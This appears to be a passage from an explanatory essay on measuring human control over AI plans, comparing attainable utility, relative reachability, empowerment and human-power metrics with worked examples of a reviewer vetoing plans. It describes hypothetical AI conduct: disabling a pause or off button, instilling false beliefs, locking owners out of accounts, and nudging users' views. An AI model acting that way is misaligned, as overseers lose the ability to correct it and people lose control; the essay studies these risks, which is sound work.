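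As few as five random goals were enough in one set of trials. Turner and colleagues conclude that the abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together, so protecting arbitrary goals also protects the one that people turn out to want. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) needed only one random goal in four much more complicated tasks, based on Conway's Game of Life. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces attainable utility with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the size of the penalty during operation to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

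### Reachable situations

The nearest alternative counts situations instead of goals. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of a situation as how likely the agent is to get there if it tries, with an optional discount for the time it takes. *Relative reachability* is the average loss over all situations:

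loss = average over all situations of max(reachability under the baseline − reachability now, 0).

A simpler test would check only whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. Breaking one vase and breaking a hundred would count the same, since neither is reversible. This test scored 0, on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour, in a grid world where the agent could push a box to a recoverable or an unrecoverable place. Relative reachability and attainable utility both scored close to 1.

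The agent's behavior in the experiments also depended on the baseline. When Krakovna and colleagues compared the world with its starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because eating is irreversible. When they compared it with a world in which the agent had never acted, some versions rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoided both problems. But if the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any step leads to a crash, so it could spill coffee in the car without a penalty because the crash would spill it anyway.

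Relative reachability failed two of the five tests by Turner and colleagues, the off-switch and the vase. They thought it failed because of its baseline and because it ignores gains, and they expected it to pass all five tests if both were changed.

### From the AI's options to the person's

These measures, as published, calculate what the AI can still achieve, not what people can, as Heitzig and Potham (2026) point out in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Measuring a person's control with attainable utility means calculating the person's attainable utility rather than the AI's. The two can differ greatly. If an AI changes the password to a company's accounts and keeps the new one to itself, it can still do almost everything it could before, but the owner can't. Non-obstruction, which Carey and Everitt analyse, does take the person's perspective, since it concerns how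 well off she is.

Suppose the reviewer runs a small company and has five goals. The numbers are her chances of achieving each goal if she pursued it. They are invented, like those in the menu and gate examples.

| Goal | Before the plan | After an ordinary plan | After the catastrophic plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch a product | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Keep the main customers | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
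| Pay the staff | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Open a second office | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Sell the company | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| **Average change** | | **0.04** | **0.65** |

In the gate example, nothing happens after a rejection, so rejecting the catastrophic plan prevents an average change of 0.65. In the menu example, suppose all seven harmless plans are like the ordinary one. The expected change is 0.116 if the person does nothing and 0.04 if she rejects the catastrophic plan, so her rejection prevents 0.076.

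Nobody had to put a figure on the catastrophe or say which goal the person actually has. The catastrophic plan ranks as worse on any weighting of the five goals, because it changes the chance of achieving each one by at least 0.45, while the ordinary plan changes none by more than 0.1. But chances can't fall below zero, so the average change in this case could never exceed 0.7, however terrible the plan.

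### Empowerment

A different approach counts the person's options in bits, without listing any goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced *empowerment* in 2005 to describe how much influence an organism or robot has over what it later perceives. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe it as essentially "quantifying the options available and visible to the organism". Its definition is

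empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S) over all ways of choosing A,

where A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, S is what it perceives afterwards, and I is their mutual information. Both influence and perception matter, as *Empowerment* (2013) explains. An action whose effects the agent can't perceive adds nothing.

When outcomes don't depend on chance, the formula reduces to counting the states the agent can reach. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an empowerment of zero for an agent whose actions do nothing and log₂ N bits for an agent that can bring about any of N distinguishable states at will.

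Because of the maximum, empowerment measures what the person could do, whatever she actually does. At the gate, approving and rejecting lead to two different results, so the reviewer has 1 bit of empowerment for each plan. Over 1,000 plans she has 1,000 bits, even if she approves everything unread, as long as she can see afterwards what happened to each plan. Entropy measures how unpredictably a reviewer uses her veto, and a perfect reviewer's decisions over the same 1,000 plans have only about 6 bits of it.

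Suppose a person can reach 1,024 distinguishable situations, and a catastrophe would leave only one, reducing her empowerment from 10 bits to 0. In the menu example, the AI would carry out the catastrophic plan one time in eight, so her rejection preserves 1.25 bits on average if the other plans leave her options intact. For different probabilities of catastrophe, the table compares this average with the selection bits, which measure how far the rejection narrows the default.

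| Probability of the catastrophe | Selection bits in the rejection | Empowerment preserved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.0014 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 1/8 | 0.19 bits | 1.25 bits |
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 5 bits |
| 0.99 | 6.6 bits | 9.9 bits |
| 1 | infinite | 10 bits |

Both columns are in bits, but selection bits measure the control she exercised in one act, while the other column measures the control she kept for later acts. The bits exercised exceed the bits preserved only when the catastrophe is more than about 99.9 per cent certain. At the gate, rejecting a catastrophic plan preserves all 10 bits, but a perfect reviewer preserves an average of 0.005 bits per plan.

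Empowerment is logarithmic, so it gives the last few options much weight. Going from 1,024 situations to 512 lowers it by 1 bit, and so does going from two to one. Relative reachability, without a discount for time, counts the first loss as half of everything and the second as almost nothing. People with only two options left may think that empowerment better describes losing one of them.

Empowerment has some connection to how people experience control. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites research in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and did better at a control task when their empowerment was high.

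### Options that nobody wants

Empowerment doesn't depend on which options a person has. If a plan removed all 1,024 situations she could reach and opened up 1,024 others, her empowerment would still be 10 bits. Krakovna and colleagues gave this as a reason that a penalty on lost empowerment would miss some side effects. Relative reachability would count the loss of each original situation.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives a sharper example. A person has three steps and four possible goals. One version of a robot gives her a board with seven switches, and at each step she can flip one or leave them all alone. She has eight choices per step, so her empowerment is 9 bits, but none of the switches helps with any goal. Another version lets her reach whichever goal she wants.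 Only 13 courses of events are then possible, because she can reach one of four goals at one of three steps or reach none. Her empowerment is only log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits, so a robot that maximized it would give her the switches instead.

The reviewer can influence something she cares about and still lack control over it. Suppose someone secretly swaps the labels on her approve and reject buttons. Her empowerment is still 1 bit per plan, because her presses determine the result as much as before, but every catastrophic plan she tries to reject now goes ahead. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a related quantity, how much an onlooker could learn about a person's goal from what happens, has the same weakness. In their example with two goals, this quantity is 0.9 bits when the person reaches the intended goal 90 per cent of the time, and it is still 0.9 bits when a swap means that she never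 reaches it.

### Measuring human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, combine the list of goals with the bits. They calculate the probability p that a person would achieve each possible goal if she pursued it, and define her power as

power = log₂ Σ p^ζ,

with one term for each goal. The number ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, and they suggest 2, which favours reliable options. Someone who can choose between two certain results has 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses with four different results has 0 bits. If she can achieve any of k goals for certain, her power is log₂ k.

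Before any plan goes ahead, the company owner's power is log₂ 2.55, or 1.35 bits. An ordinary plan raises it slightly, to 1.38, because squaring gives the most weight to her best prospects. The catastrophic plan lowers it to −6.32, where a negative value means she has almost no control. Her rejection on the menu therefore preserves 0.96 bits on average, about five times its selection bits.

Unlike empowerment, this measure allows for human error. Suppose each button achieves a different goal, and a person is nine times as likely to press the button she wants as any particular wrong one. Her power is 0.70 bits with two buttons and 1.34 bits with eight, but only 1.17 bits with 16, because she presses the wrong button more often. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, she has the most power with eight buttons. The empowerment of someone who never presses the wrong button would be 1 bit with two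 buttons, 3 bits with eight and 4 bits with 16.

Heitzig and Potham want an AI to maximize a combined measure of this power for everyone it affects, without guessing anyone's goals. Their analysis predicts that such an AI would sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying an order, because this corrects human errors and postpones irreversible actions. In one simple model, if the person makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time, the AI asks twice. They also ran a small grid-world experiment with a person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, although nobody had told it where the person wanted to go.

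These measures often disagree about which situation is best. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared them in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In 57.8 per cent of environments, the state with the highest empowerment also revealed the most about the person's goal. In only 41.8 per cent, the state that revealed the most about the goal also ranked best on a score based on human power. The researchers also caution that none of their quantities is "the amount of control the human exerted".

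### Which goals count?

Every measure based on goals depends on which goals are listed. If we add a sixth goal that the company owner is certain to achieve whatever happens, the catastrophe reduces her power by 1.81 bits instead of 7.67. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 version similarly requires that at least one goal on the list is already achieved in every possible situation, so power never falls below zero.

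The choice of goals may matter when a plan affects only one of them. A plan that leaked a company's trade secrets might ruin one of the owner's goals and leave the rest alone, so the owner's average ability across 100 goals would barely change. The experiments with random goals suggest that most abilities rise and fall together, which would make the choice matter little, but they used artificial agents in grid worlds, where a blocked path or a shutdown interferes with almost everything.

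Another reply is to give important goals more weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning such weights for situations from human feedback. This would again require a statement of what the person values, which these measures had seemed to avoid. A less demanding test is to try many weightings and check whether the catastrophe ranks worst every time, as it does for the five goals in the table.

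### Should gains count against a plan?

Suppose a plan would raise the company owner's chance of achieving each of her five goals to 0.95. The average change would be 0.25, about six times that of the ordinary plan, so a person who rejected it would seem to have prevented a large impact. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing gains can keep an agent from making improvements that people want.

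Penalizing gains was meant to stop an AI from protecting itself against being switched off. That concerns the AI's attainable utility, not the person's, so we can ignore the person's gains and count only their losses. The ordinary plan then scores 0.02, the excellent plan 0 and the catastrophe still 0.65. The scores of the ordinary and excellent plans show that neither does much damage, but they don't measure how much good either does.

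Heitzig and Potham go further and count gains in human power in a plan's favour, but this brings back the problem with the off-switch. They expect that an AI that maximizes human power would usually leave its pause button working but disable a button that destroys it, because people could do less without the AI. An AI that considered itself very useful might disable the pause button as well. It might also give people false beliefs about each other if that helped them achieve more. A person could have great power by this measure and still have lost her veto over the AI.

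### Harm to other people

If a plan would leak the medical records of a million strangers, the reviewer might have the same options whether she approved or rejected it. Her rejection would then preserve nothing by any measure of her own options, even though the leak would be a disaster.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, show that one person's options can grow at another's expense. In their grid worlds, an assistant moves boxes to help one user while a bystander pursues separate goals. They trained the assistant to increase the user's influence over future situations, then compared the bystander's influence with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Depending on the conditions, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27 to 96 per cent of the environments.

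The natural reply is to measure everyone's options, but someone then has to decide how to combine them. If we simply add up the bits, a catastrophe that takes 10 bits from each of 1,000 people costs 10,000 bits, but a large enough gain for one person can make up for another's total loss. Heitzig and Potham reject such trades. With the setting they recommended in 2025, their 2026 formula is

combined power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−power of each person).

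If someone loses her last choice between two options, her power falls from 1 bit to 0, and no gain for one other person who already has at least 1 bit can make up for the loss in combined power. But combined power depends only weakly on the number of victims. Suppose the reviewer and 1,000 strangers have 10 bits of power each. A plan that takes all 10 bits from one stranger lowers combined power by about 1 bit, while a plan that takes them from all 1,000 lowers it by only 10.

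People can also lose control while keeping all their options. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, measures disempowerment by outcomes rather than capacities. For example, a user might adopt an assistant's view of whether economic needs should come before environmental protection without noticing the pressure. She could still reach any other conclusion, so her empowerment and attainable utility may be unchanged. Similarly, a reviewer who has come to accept an AI's judgement of what counts as a catastrophe can still reject every plan but may no longer see a reason to.
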